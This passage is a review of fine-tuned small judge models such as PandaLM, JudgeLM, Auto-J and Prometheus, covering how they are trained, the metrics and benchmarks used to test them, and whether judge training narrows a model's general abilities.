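# Fine-tuned small judge models: what they gain in judging and what they lose in general capability

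## What a fine-tuned judge is and how it is tested

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other language models. Developers use judge models to rank systems, to check whether a new version of a product beats the old one, and to score a model's attempts during training. Often the judge is a large commercial model guided only by grading instructions in its prompt. To make a fine-tuned judge, developers take an existing model, usually a small one with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up a model), and train it further on examples of evaluation. The original model is the judge's parent.

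Researchers disagree about what this training does. Some report that small fine-tuned judges match human preferences about as well as much larger models do. Others argue that the training turns a model into a classifier that can do little besides sort answers like those it trained on. Still others report that judging can improve together with general capability, meaning everything else a model can do, such as following instructions, answering questions, reasoning and coding.

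### Why models grade models, and why some graders are small

Open-ended answers are hard to score by simple rules. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a question asking how many albums the Rosslyn Mountain Boys, a band that released two, would have made with two more. One model correctly answered "4", while another broke off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". ROUGE-1, an older metric that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, gives the correct answer 0.00 and the fragment 0.30.

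Human readers would not make that mistake, but they are slow and expensive, so a judge model is used as a cheaper substitute. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) call human annotation the gold standard but say it is impractical early in a model's development, or for projects that track quality across many languages and tasks.

It is not always cheap. *SLMJury* (2026) puts the bill for a commercial judge at

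C = N × (α·B_in + β·B)

where N is the number of answers to grade, B_in the length of the prompt, B the length of the output, and α and β the provider's prices for input and output. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Qwen 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at $0.20 for either. With prompts of 1,500 tokens and outputs of 300, a run of 100,000 verdicts costs $675 on the first and $36 on the second. In one project that *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes, where the task was to convert files, the judge calls cost more than twice as much as the conversion.

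A group that keeps a judge's weights on its own machines also avoids privacy and reproducibility problems. A commercial provider receives every prompt and answer that its customers want graded, and it can change or withdraw the model. Lushtaku and colleagues cite the example of GPT-4o, which several benchmarks used as their judge and which OpenAI is retiring.

These are good reasons to run a small open model, but they justify fine-tuning one only if the training improves its judging. The cost argument has also weakened since the first fine-tuned judges appeared. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) complained in *Prometheus* that grading four kinds of model in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Lushtaku and colleagues report that 1,000 verdicts from Gemma 4 31B, an open model without judge training, cost 25 cents at 2026 prices.

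### How the training works

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual procedure for building a fine-tuned judge into three steps: collecting data, designing a prompt and fine-tuning the model.

The training data consist of instructions, answers from several models, and a verdict on the answers. The verdicts come from people or from a stronger model, called the teacher. Zhu and colleagues paid about $4,000 for 100,000 training examples with GPT-4 as teacher. Teachers make mistakes, which developers try to filter out. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, discarded every pair on which their teacher, GPT-3.5, changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which left 300,000 examples. Questions with a known solution can be labeled without a teacher. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned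 LLM-Judges*, sampled 20 answers per question from each model and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so that a judge could not learn to rely on differences in style between models.

Next, the developers choose a prompt template, a standard text with slots for the instruction and the answers. The template determines what kind of verdict the judge gives. In pairwise selection, the judge chooses the better of two answers to the same instruction. In pointwise grading, it scores a single answer, usually against a rubric, a set of written criteria for what to reward and how to score. The judge may also write a critique explaining its verdict. Here is one example of each form.

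| | Pairwise, from Zhu and colleagues | Pointwise, from Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | How many albums would the band have made with two more? | Explain photosynthesis to a middle school student |
| Answers to judge | (1) "4"; (2) "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" | One accurate explanation, heavy with words like "chloroplasts" and with chemical formulas |
| Further material | A reference answer: two albums and two more make four | A rubric from 1 (incomprehensible to a non-expert) to 5 (completely clear), and a reference answer worth 5 that likens plants to little chefs |
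| Output to reproduce | Scores of 10 and 1, then the reason: the second answer is incomplete | A critique of the technical terms, then the score 3 |

In the pairwise case, the higher score wins and equal scores are a tie. The photosynthesis item comes from Kim and colleagues' test set, which they built the same way as their training data. This makes it an in-domain test, so a judge's results on it are weak evidence of how it handles other kinds of material.

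The last step is the fine-tuning itself, most often supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given example outputs. Write x for the filled-in template and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the desired output. The loss on one example is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the correct next token, and the sum runs over all T tokens. Suppose the teacher's next token is the score "3". If the model gives it a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. Training adjusts θ to make the average loss over all examples smaller. Kim and colleagues count only the tokens of the critique and the score, because their judge did worse when the prompt's tokens also entered the sum.

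Each token counts equally in the training loss, so a one-token score after a hundred-token critique supplies about one percent of the terms. The critique still seems to help. When Wang and colleagues trained their judge on verdicts without reasons or reference answers, its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 47.3%. The loss also covers only judging, so it cannot reflect a decline in any other ability unless the makers mix in general instruction data (ordinary prompts and answers, unrelated to judging).

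Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of SFT, or combine the two. DPO needs two judge outputs for the same input, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one. It raises the first output's probability relative to the second's, measured against a fixed reference model.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label. Random guessing scores 50% when there are two possible verdicts and about 33% when a tie is also allowed.

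F1 exposes a judge that neglects one of the verdicts. For ties, precision is the share of the judge's "tie" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of true ties that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers then average the F1 values of the different verdicts. The test set of Wang and colleagues has 422 pairs in which the first answer is better, 472 in which the second is, and 105 ties. A judge that picked the first answer in every tied pair and got everything else right would have an accuracy of 89%, but an F1 of only 63% with the three verdicts weighted equally.

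For pointwise scores the usual measure is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores aᵢ and the scores bᵢ of people or a stronger model, where ā and b̄ are the averages:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A constant offset doesn't change it, so a judge that always scores exactly one point below the human graders still gets a 1.

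A pairwise judge's verdict often depends on which answer comes first in the prompt, which plain accuracy doesn't reveal. Consistent accuracy accounts for this by testing every pair in both orders. Under Singh and colleagues' definition, a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It gets 80 pairs right in the first order, 76 in the second, and 65 in both. Its average accuracy is 78%, and its consistent accuracy is 65%. Of the other 35 pairs, it gets 15 right only in the first order, 11 only in the second, and 9 in neither. On the 26 pairs it gets right in only one order, it chooses the same position both times, even though the answers have swapped places.

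The two measures also have different chance levels. Coin-flipping scores 50% on accuracy but only 25% on consistent accuracy, because it must be right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% on accuracy and 0% on consistent accuracy. A consistent accuracy of 45% is therefore far better than guessing, even though it is below 50%. Zhu and colleagues also report consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its verdict when the answers are swapped, whether or not the verdict is right. In the example above, consistency would be 74%.

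Six benchmarks, or standard test sets, carry much of the later evidence.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | Judging: picking the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning |
| JudgeBench | Judging: telling a correct answer from an incorrect one on hard questions |
| LLMBar | Judging: picking the answer that follows the instruction, even when the other is more fluent or longer |
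| IFEval | General: obeying constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| MMLU-Pro | General: knowledge and reasoning, with 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields |
| Arena-Hard | General: answering 500 difficult user prompts; the score is the win rate against a baseline model's answers |

Unlike IFEval and MMLU-Pro, Arena-Hard uses a judge model to decide which response wins, so any biases in that judge affect its scores.

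### Against a frontier model, or against the parent

A fine-tuned judge's score means little without a baseline, and people debating these judges often conflate two. One is a frontier model (one of the strongest general models of the day), and the other is the model the judge was fine-tuned from.

A fine-tuned judge can look weak compared with GPT-4 but strong compared with its parent model. On the human-labelled test of Wang and colleagues, their 7-billion-parameter judge reached an accuracy of 59.3%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. The parent, LLaMA-7B, reached 12.1% with no examples in its prompt and 24.8% with five. Kim and colleagues found an even wider spread when they correlated scores with GPT-4's on 80 conversations. Their 13-billion-parameter judge had a Pearson correlation of 0.473 and its parent −0.020, while GPT-4 correlated with its own repeated scores at 0.952.

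Anyone choosing a judge needs to compare fine-tuned judges with frontier models, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of judge training, because the models also differ in size, age and everything their developers did before any judge training. In tests by Lushtaku and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B, which had no judge training, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 with human preferences (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Skywork-Critic-70B, a fine-tuned judge more than twice its size, had a kappa of 0.08 and cost three times as much per verdict. These results are a good reason to choose Gemma, but they are not evidence that judge training harmed Skywork-Critic, because the tests did not include its parent model.

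Only a comparison with the parent model shows what the training did, and the parent must be tested fairly. LLaMA-7B's 12.1% is well below random guessing. It had no training in following instructions, and Wang and colleagues could not get it to keep to their output format, so they had to infer its verdicts from the probabilities it gave to each option. Similarly, Vicuna-13B, the parent of Zhu and colleagues' mid-sized judge, failed to output a pair of scores on 77% of the questions. Some of the gain in these early studies therefore came from learning the output format. Current small models follow formats much better, so they probably gain less from judge training in this respect.

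Measuring a loss also requires comparing the judge with its parent model. If a small judge does badly on IFEval, its parent may have done just as badly, in which case the judge training did not cause the low score. Huang and colleagues compared four fine-tuned judges mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That comparison can show that a judge is no substitute for GPT-4, but not how much of the gap existed before the judge training.

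## The case that small fine-tuned judges match human preferences

Between June 2023 and May 2024, researchers released five open judge models and reported that they agreed with human raters at or near the level of the best commercial models. Wang and colleagues built PandaLM, Zhu and colleagues built JudgeLM, and Kim and colleagues built Prometheus. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced Auto-J in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, and Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) introduced the successor to Prometheus in *Prometheus 2*.

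Proponents argue that a small model can learn judging as a separate skill. Kim and colleagues reason that a judge given a rubric and a reference answer doesn't have to solve the task, only grade the response. Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that a specialized judge can outperform the general model whose verdicts it was trained on, at least on some judging tests.

The general models are mostly GPT-4 and its cheaper predecessor, GPT-3.5. Newer models have superseded both, so "on par with GPT-4" in these papers refers to an old standard. The five judges were trained on quite different data.

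| Judge | Parent model | Training data | Source of the verdicts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA-7B; a larger version uses Llama-2-70B | 300,000 pairs | GPT-3.5 | First, second or tie; a reason; a reference answer |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna (a chat version of LLaMA) at 7B, 13B and 33B | 100,000 pairs | GPT-4 | Two scores from 1 to 10, then a reason |
| Auto-J | Llama-2-Chat 13B | 3,436 pairs and 960 single answers | GPT-4, with a human check on the pairs | A critique with a choice or a rating |
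| Prometheus | Llama-2-Chat at 7B and 13B | 100,000 single answers | GPT-4 | A critique, then a score from 1 to 5 |
| Prometheus 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | The Prometheus data plus 200,000 pairs | GPT-4 | A critique, then a score from 1 to 5 or a choice |

### PandaLM and the first human test set

Wang and colleagues wanted a judge specifically to compare versions of a model that differ only in their training settings. They took instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000, and had five models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answer them.

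Wang and colleagues' test set is more important than their judge because others reused it. Three trained annotators labeled about 2,500 pairs, and Wang and colleagues dropped those on which the annotators strongly disagreed. That left 999 pairs, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.85 and 0.88. The test therefore covers cases that people find fairly clear and provides little evidence about contested ones.

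The 7B judge's accuracy on the 999 pairs was 59.3%, below GPT-3.5's 63.0% and GPT-4's 66.5%, although the abstract calls it "comparable" to both. The 70B version reached 66.9%, four more correct pairs than GPT-4, and had a larger lead on F1, 69.2% to 61.8%.

The scoring rule lowered all these scores. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted. The annotators found 105 ties, but GPT-4 ended up with 330 and PandaLM-7B with 297. At least 225 of GPT-4's ties must be wrong, so it could not have scored above 77.5% even if all its other verdicts were right. A judge whose verdicts conflict less often has an advantage on this test even if it is no better at telling good answers from bad.

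There is little human evidence beyond general instructions. Wang and colleagues also tested PandaLM on law and biomedical questions, using labels from GPT-4. The 7B judge's accuracy was between 47% and 62%, and the 70B judge's between 66% and 77%. People checked only 30 of the biomedical cases and found that PandaLM-7B and GPT-4 tended to prefer the same one of the two answering models.

PandaLM worked for its intended purpose, choosing training settings. For each of the five models, Wang and colleagues searched 80 combinations of settings and used PandaLM-7B to pick the best. Human raters then compared the result with the same model trained under Alpaca's default settings. Over 170 instructions, they preferred the PandaLM-selected version on 79.8 and the default on 25.2, averaged over the five models. Some of that gain may come from trying many settings rather than from the quality of the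 judge, but this is one of the few results in this literature where people rated the models a judge helped select and not just the judge's verdicts.

### JudgeLM and its three devices

Zhu and colleagues changed the teacher, the size of the judge and the training method. They drew 105,000 tasks from four public instruction sets, using 100,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. They collected answers from 11 open models and paired the answers at random. GPT-4 scored each pair twice, once with a reference answer in its prompt and once without.

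The better data made a difference. LLaMA-7B trained on only 3,500 of these examples agreed with GPT-4 on 71.3% of the validation pairs. PandaLM, fine-tuned from the same base model on 300,000 examples, agreed on 68.6%. The validation set favors the first model because it comes from the same source as the 3,500 examples, but PandaLM had about 86 times as many training examples.

Zhu and colleagues also identified three biases in fine-tuned judges and designed a device against each.

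Swap augmentation targets position bias, the dependence on answer order that shows up in consistent accuracy. The developers take a training example, swap the two answers and their scores, and renumber the answers in GPT-4's explanation to match. The judge then sees the same answers with the same verdict in both orders, so position no longer helps it predict the score.

Knowledge bias arises when the parent model never learned the facts needed to answer a question. One question asked which of seven companies make semiconductors and which sell cloud software. The first answer labeled Intel and AMD as semiconductor firms, though it contradicted itself halfway through, and the second labeled both as cloud-software companies. Without a reference, JudgeLM scored the first answer 2 and the second 8. Reference support adds a reference answer to the judge's prompt and trains the judge on verdicts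 that GPT-4 gave with the same reference in its prompt. With the reference, JudgeLM scored the first answer 8 and the second 3.

Format bias is a side effect of judge training. A judge trained without references does worse when its prompt includes one, even though it has more information. Reference drop counters this by randomly replacing some training examples that have references with versions that don't, so that one judge learns to handle both kinds of prompt.

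Zhu and colleagues measured the effects on a 7B judge trained on 3,500 examples. In the table, "pull to first" is the share of pairs where swapping the answers shifts the verdict toward whichever answer comes first.

| Training | Reference in the test prompt? | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Pull to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No references | No | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% |
| No references, with swap augmentation | No | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% |
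| No references | Yes | 73.1% | 67.8% | 29.4% |
| References throughout | Yes | 80.2% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
| References throughout | No | 75.7% | 73.4% | 20.9% |
| Reference drop | No | 76.9% | 77.1% | 17.3% |
| Reference drop | Yes | 80.4% | 81.2% | 11.5% |

Swap augmentation improved consistency by 5.4 points but barely changed agreement. References had the largest effect on agreement. The third row is the most interesting for the question of narrowing, because an unfamiliar but helpful addition to the prompt lowered the judge's agreement by almost 3 points and its consistency by nearly 6. Reference drop fixed that weakness because the developers knew about it and could put both formats in the training data.

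### What "above 90%" means

JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4, its teacher, is above 90% on the 5,000 validation tasks. The best-known claim for JudgeLM is that this agreement, "exceeding 90%", surpasses agreement between humans. The human figure, 82%, is the highest agreement between people on MT-Bench, a different test with 80 multi-turn questions. Because the two figures measure different things on different material, comparing them doesn't support the claim.

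The 33B judge reached 90.1% agreement with GPT-4 without the three devices. With the devices, agreement was 89.0% on prompts without references and 89.3% on prompts with references, while consistency on prompts without references rose from 87.9% to 91.4%. The smaller judges show the same trade-off. At 7B, agreement without references fell from 83.7% to 81.1%. Zhu and colleagues accepted slightly lower agreement with GPT-4 in exchange for verdicts that depend less on the order of the answers, which seems like a good trade-off for anyone using the judge.

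Larger models and more training data both helped. Among the plain versions, going from 3,500 to 100,000 examples raised the 7B judge from 75.9% to 83.7%. The 33B judge scored higher, at 85.4%, with only 3,500 examples.

Zhu and colleagues made three comparisons with human judgments. The cleanest uses PandaLM's 999 pairs. JudgeLM trained on none of them, and about half fall in task categories missing from its own validation set. The 7B judge agreed with the annotators on 65.1% of the pairs, the 13B on 69.0% and the 33B on 75.2%, while GPT-4 agreed on 66.5%. This is the paper's best evidence that a student model can outperform its teacher. However, if Zhu and colleagues kept the tie rule described above, JudgeLM's training for consistency would help its score.

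In the second comparison, the text-only JudgeLM-33B graded a vision model's answers on the MM-Vet benchmark against reference answers. It agreed with human graders on 91.7% of the answers. GPT-4 agreed on 86.7% with no examples in its prompt and 95.6% with seven, so the ranking depends on how many examples GPT-4 gets.

The third comparison used one person's verdicts on JudgeLM's own benchmark as the ground truth. JudgeLM-33B matched that person 90.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% for its teacher, GPT-4, and 79.8% for a second person. The result is striking, but it rests on one person's taste, and the authors did the human annotation themselves.

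JudgeLM's speed claim holds up if the judge skips its explanations. The model writes its scores first, so a user can stop it after a few tokens. Used this way, the 7B judge gets through 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes on eight A100s, which are data-center graphics processors. With explanations, it needs 50 minutes on the same hardware. The order of output seems to have little effect on accuracy. The version that scored first agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of pairs, against 75.5% for a version that explained first.

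### Auto-J: a teacher checked against human votes

Li and colleagues used far less data and chose it more carefully. They defined 58 scenarios, such as planning, summarizing or writing code, and wrote 332 criteria for judging the answers. Most of their data came from public datasets in which people had voted on pairs of model answers.

Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 wrote every judgment in Auto-J's training data. For pairs, GPT-4 had the scenario's criteria in its prompt, and they discarded each judgment whose verdict conflicted with the existing human vote. The 960 single-answer judgments had no such check. GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, then merged them and added a rating. At least one later comparison of judge models credits humans with the labels, whereas *Self-Judge* (2024) describes Auto-J as distilled from GPT-4.

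The criteria appear only in GPT-4's prompt. When Li and colleagues also gave them to Auto-J, the model often just paraphrased them, so they left the criteria out and let Auto-J learn them from the judgments it was trained to reproduce. Like Zhu and colleagues, they included every pair in both orders.

The Eval-P test set has 1,392 response pairs, 24 from each scenario, with human verdicts that allow ties. The score is consistent accuracy, which counts a judge as correct only if it matches the human verdict in both orders of the pair. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would score about 11%.

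| Judge | Agreement with humans on Eval-P | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B (parent) | 29.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 46.1% | 69.9% |
| Auto-J 13B | 55.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 85.9% |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples made Auto-J, a 13B model, a much better judge than a related model five times its size that had not been trained for judging. Much of the gain must come from consistency, since the model it was fine-tuned from gave inconsistent verdicts on more than half of the pairs, and each of those counted as an error. Auto-J's results against GPT-4 varied by task. It matched human preferences slightly more often in general communication (55.2% to 52.4%), but was about 6 points behind in creative and functional writing, 12.5 on exam questions and 21 on code. Judging answers that can be plainly wrong depends more on subject knowledge,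 and a 13B model has less of it.

Li and colleagues also had four graduate students and GPT-4 compare critiques of 232 answers. Both the students and GPT-4 preferred Auto-J's critiques to those of every other model, including GPT-4's own. Li and colleagues caution that the clear layout of Auto-J's critiques may have led GPT-4 to give less weight to their content.

Agreement looks much higher for whole systems than for individual answers. Auto-J's average ratings for 53 open models on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, correlated at 0.96 with GPT-4's ranking. In another test, the correlation with GPT-4's ratings of individual answers was only 0.57. Averaging over many answers cancels out a judge's random errors, so a judge that is mediocre on single answers can still rank systems well.

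One Auto-J ablation complicates the case for critiques. A version trained to give only the verdict scored 55.0% on Eval-P, while the score reported alongside it for Auto-J itself was 54.8%. But PandaLM lost 12 points without its reasons and reference answers. The difference might be because Auto-J's base model had instruction training and PandaLM's did not, but neither team tested that.

### Prometheus: grading by the user's own rubric

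PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J each learned a general standard for good answers. Kim and colleagues wanted a judge that would apply criteria set by the user, such as whether a reply is safe for children or formal enough to send to a boss. The prompt for their judge, Prometheus, therefore includes the user's rubric and a reference answer, as in the photosynthesis example above.

In one example, the question is why someone might shop at a small local business despite higher prices. The answer lists six sensible reasons, including personal service and support for the local economy, and a judge of general helpfulness might well give it full marks. However, the rubric measures whether the answer takes a balanced view, and the reference answer also covers the price, convenience and range of large chains. Prometheus gave the answer a 4 and pointed to that omission, and GPT-4 gave the same score for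 much the same reason.

To get training data with many different rubrics, Kim and colleagues wrote 50 themselves and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five answers to each instruction, one for every score. They told GPT-4 which score each answer should earn and had it write a critique explaining that score, and nobody graded the finished answers. The training data therefore had exactly 20,000 examples of each score. They kept the answers about equally long so that the judge couldn't learn to reward length.

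Of these additions, the reference answer helped the most. On rubrics that the 7B judge had not seen in training, its correlation with the intended scores was 0.847. The correlation fell to 0.626 without reference answers, 0.673 without critiques, and 0.745 without rubrics. This supports the paper's explanation that with a reference answer, the judge does not have to solve the task itself. The reported performance therefore depends on the user having a good answer to begin with.

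The headline result is a correlation of 0.897 between the 13B Prometheus judge's scores and human scores, against 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. The comparison used only 45 answers, some of them from Prometheus's in-domain test, and left out math and coding questions. With so few answers, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94. Prometheus was therefore far better than GPT-3.5 on these answers, but the sample is too small to show whether it was better than GPT-4. Kim and colleagues say that GPT-4 would be hard to beat on the questions they excluded.

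The same raters preferred Prometheus's critiques to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time and to GPT-3.5's 79.6% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's critiques mainly for being too general and Prometheus's mainly for being too harsh. These preferences don't measure accuracy, though. One question asked which way a man is facing if he looks at a pole just after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right. He is facing south, but the answer under review said east. GPT-4's critique named the right direction and gave the answer a 3, while Prometheus's said he was facing west and gave it a 1. The raters faulted GPT-4's critique as too abstract.

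Results on larger tests are more modest. The next table shows the correlation with GPT-4's scores on the in-domain test with new rubrics and on two outside sets, Vicuna Bench (80 chat prompts) and FLASK (200 prompts with 12 broad rubrics). The last two rows show accuracy against human choices on HHH Alignment (221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and on the human votes for MT-Bench.

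| Test | Llama-2-Chat 13B (parent) | Prometheus 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, new rubrics | 0.450 | 0.860 | 0.743 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.466 | 0.925 |
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.467 | 0.835 |
| HHH Alignment, human choices | 73.8% | 79.2% | 88.7% |
| MT-Bench, human choices | 52.3% | 57.7% | 63.9% |

Prometheus beats GPT-4 only in the first row, where GPT-4 was told to write responses that deserved certain scores and those scores became the labels. These responses are in the same style as Prometheus's training data. GPT-4 has the advantage in the next two rows, because the labels are scores it gave in other runs. The last two rows are the fairest comparison. Training added a little over 5 points there, but Prometheus still scored 6 to 9 points below GPT-4. Any gain in these two tests is notable, because Prometheus had never trained on pairs and got no reference answers.

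### Prometheus 2: one judge for scores and pairs

The second Prometheus was meant to handle both pointwise grading and pairwise selection, using the user's criterion in either case. Creating the pairwise data took little extra work because each instruction in the original set already had five answers with scores from 1 to 5. That makes ten possible pairs per instruction, or 200,000 pairs for 20,000 instructions, and the answer with the higher score wins. GPT-4 wrote a new critique comparing the answers in each pair.

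The obvious next step would be to train one model on everything. Instead, the developers trained two copies of the parent, one on scores and one on pairs, and merged their weights. In the simplest version of merging, every weight of the final model is an average:

θ_final = α·θ_score + (1 − α)·θ_pair

Here θ_score and θ_pair are the weights of the two judges, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each contributes. If a weight is 0.20 in one judge and 0.30 in the other, α = 0.5 makes it 0.25 in the merged model. The released models use DARE-Linear, a variant that performed best in trials.

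Their baselines are unusually fair to the parent models, because the developers reran any untrained model that gave no readable verdict until it gave one. The results therefore exclude the gain from merely learning the output format. All the labels in the following table come from people. The first row is a correlation and the others are accuracies, with ties excluded for MT-Bench and Auto-J's Eval-P.

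| Test | Mistral-7B | Prometheus 2 7B | Mixtral-8x7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK scores | 0.377 | 0.545 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.679 |
| HHH Alignment | 67.4% | 74.7% | 77.4% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| MT-Bench votes | 63.8% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 72.0% | 79.9% |
| Eval-P | 60.9% | 75.1% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 83.1% |

Averaged over the three pairwise tests, training raised the smaller model from 64.1% to 73.5% and the larger one from 74.6% to 79.2%. Each gain closed a little under half of the parent's gap to GPT-4. This is the builders' strongest evidence because it compares each judge with its own parent, uses human labels, and doesn't penalize the parent for its formatting. It supports the claim that the judges improve on their parents, but not that they match GPT-4. The gain was also smaller for the better parent, which improved by almost nothing on the MT-Bench votes.

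Mixtral scored 74.6% on the pairwise tests with no judge training. After training on scores alone, it fell to 64.4%, though its correlation with GPT-4's scores rose from 0.541 to 0.625. Training on one kind of judging can therefore damage another that the original model already did well. Mistral's average barely changed (64.1% before, 64.8% after), but it too lost 7 points on the MT-Bench votes. Joint training on scores and pairwise comparisons brought Mixtral back to 75.3%, and merging took it to 79.2%. Kim and colleagues say they can't fully explain why merging works better.

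### What the builders say about other abilities

None of the five teams compared its judge with its parent model on a standard test of instruction following, knowledge or coding. Wang and colleagues ran conventional benchmarks on the models whose training settings were selected using PandaLM, but not on PandaLM itself.

Only Zhu and colleagues directly claim that training on judge samples "does not compromise the multi-turn chat ability" of the base model, Vicuna. Their evidence is two sample conversations in which JudgeLM discusses its judgments with a user. These show that the model can still hold a conversation about judging, but without scores for both models on the same chat test, we can't tell whether any chat ability was lost.

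The JudgeLM paper tests the model on three related kinds of judging. When the reference answer was hidden inside a 400-word paragraph, the 33B judge's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 89.3% to 85.6%, so it could still find and use the answer most of the time. When it ranked three answers at once, its ranking matched the one from separate pairwise verdicts in 93.5% of cases. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages to screen for toxicity, its accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 88.1% for GPT-4. These results show that JudgeLM can do more than repeat its training format, but all three tasks are still forms of evaluation.

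Kim and colleagues suggest that the first Prometheus model's critiques may be harsh because it was trained only to evaluate, "essentially converting it to an evaluator rather than a generator." This is a conjecture about its critiques, and they did not test how well the model still works as a generator. The second Prometheus paper lists lost flexibility among its limitations, because a judge trained on one or two formats can't easily switch to a 10-point scale, a checklist or a ranking of five answers, whereas a commercial model needs only a new prompt.

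## The case that fine-tuning leaves only a narrow classifier

Developers relied heavily on tests that resembled the training data when they evaluated the first fine-tuned judges. Huang and colleagues ran four of these judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and the first Prometheus) on unfamiliar tests, formats and prompts. They concluded that fine-tuning on a single task with a fixed prompt had turned each one into a "task-specific classifier", a model that sorts answers the way its training labels did and responds to little else in the prompt.

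That conclusion combines the claim that the judges are narrow, meaning they work only on familiar material, with the claim that they have lost a general ability to follow instructions. The experiments support the first claim fairly well in some places. The second needs a comparison with the parent models, which Huang and colleagues did not run.

Their study has two versions, from 2024 and 2025. The later one adds newer general models and a retraining experiment, but drops a result on bias that weakens one of the earlier version's explanations.

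### Each judge on the others' tests

Huang and colleagues tested each released judge on the others' test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. To make PandaLM grade a single answer, they removed the second answer from its template and asked for a score from 1 to 10. They gave Prometheus, which had only graded one answer at a time, two answers in the same prompt and asked for a score for each. They also used MT-Bench's multi-turn conversations, although all four judges had been trained on single-turn exchanges.

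In the table, the Prometheus column gives the Pearson correlation on rubrics absent from Prometheus's training data. The other columns give the share of verdicts that match the labels. The rows for GPT-4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, an open general model, come from the 2025 version of Huang and colleagues' paper.

| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test | MT-Bench |
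|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.39% | 68.17% | 45.3% | 0.384 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.44% | 68.97% | 40.0% | 0.386 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.79% | 72.17% | 53.6% | 0.591 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus-13B, both answers in one prompt | 24.58% | 29.03% | 16.2% | n/a | n/a |
| Prometheus-13B, one answer at a time | 54.24% | 45.25% | 47.8% | 0.869 | 53.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.57% | 64.36% | 42.7% | 0.563 | not run |
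| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.23% | 75.97% | 57.0% | 0.741 | not run |
| GPT-4-mini | 79.17% | 76.57% | 57.4% | 0.705 | not run |
| GPT-4 | 84.24% | 75.78% | 56.9% | 0.743 | 66.9% |

Prometheus fails the worst. With two answers in one prompt, it matched only 24.58% of the labels on JudgeLM's test, which is worse than guessing among three verdicts. When it graded the answers separately and the higher score won, it reached 54.24%. On Auto-J's test, the same change raised it from 16.2% to 47.8%, above JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5. Separate grading has an advantage on that test if Huang and colleagues kept the rule that a verdict must hold in both orders, because order can't sway a judge that sees one answer at a time. Even so, Prometheus clearly had some ability to tell better answers from worse ones, and the two-answer prompt hid it.

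Judges did much better when tested in their own verdict format. JudgeLM-7B scored 68.17% on PandaLM's human-labeled test, close to PandaLM's own 68.97%, and had a higher F1 (65.18% to 60.95%). Auto-J beat PandaLM on the same test by 3 points, and all three pairwise judges beat GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues write that the four judges perform best on their own training schemes. That is right if "scheme" means the format of the verdict, but the judges' skill did carry over to pairs that other people had collected. Those pairs weren't very different from the training data, though, since JudgeLM and PandaLM both trained on versions of the Alpaca instructions.

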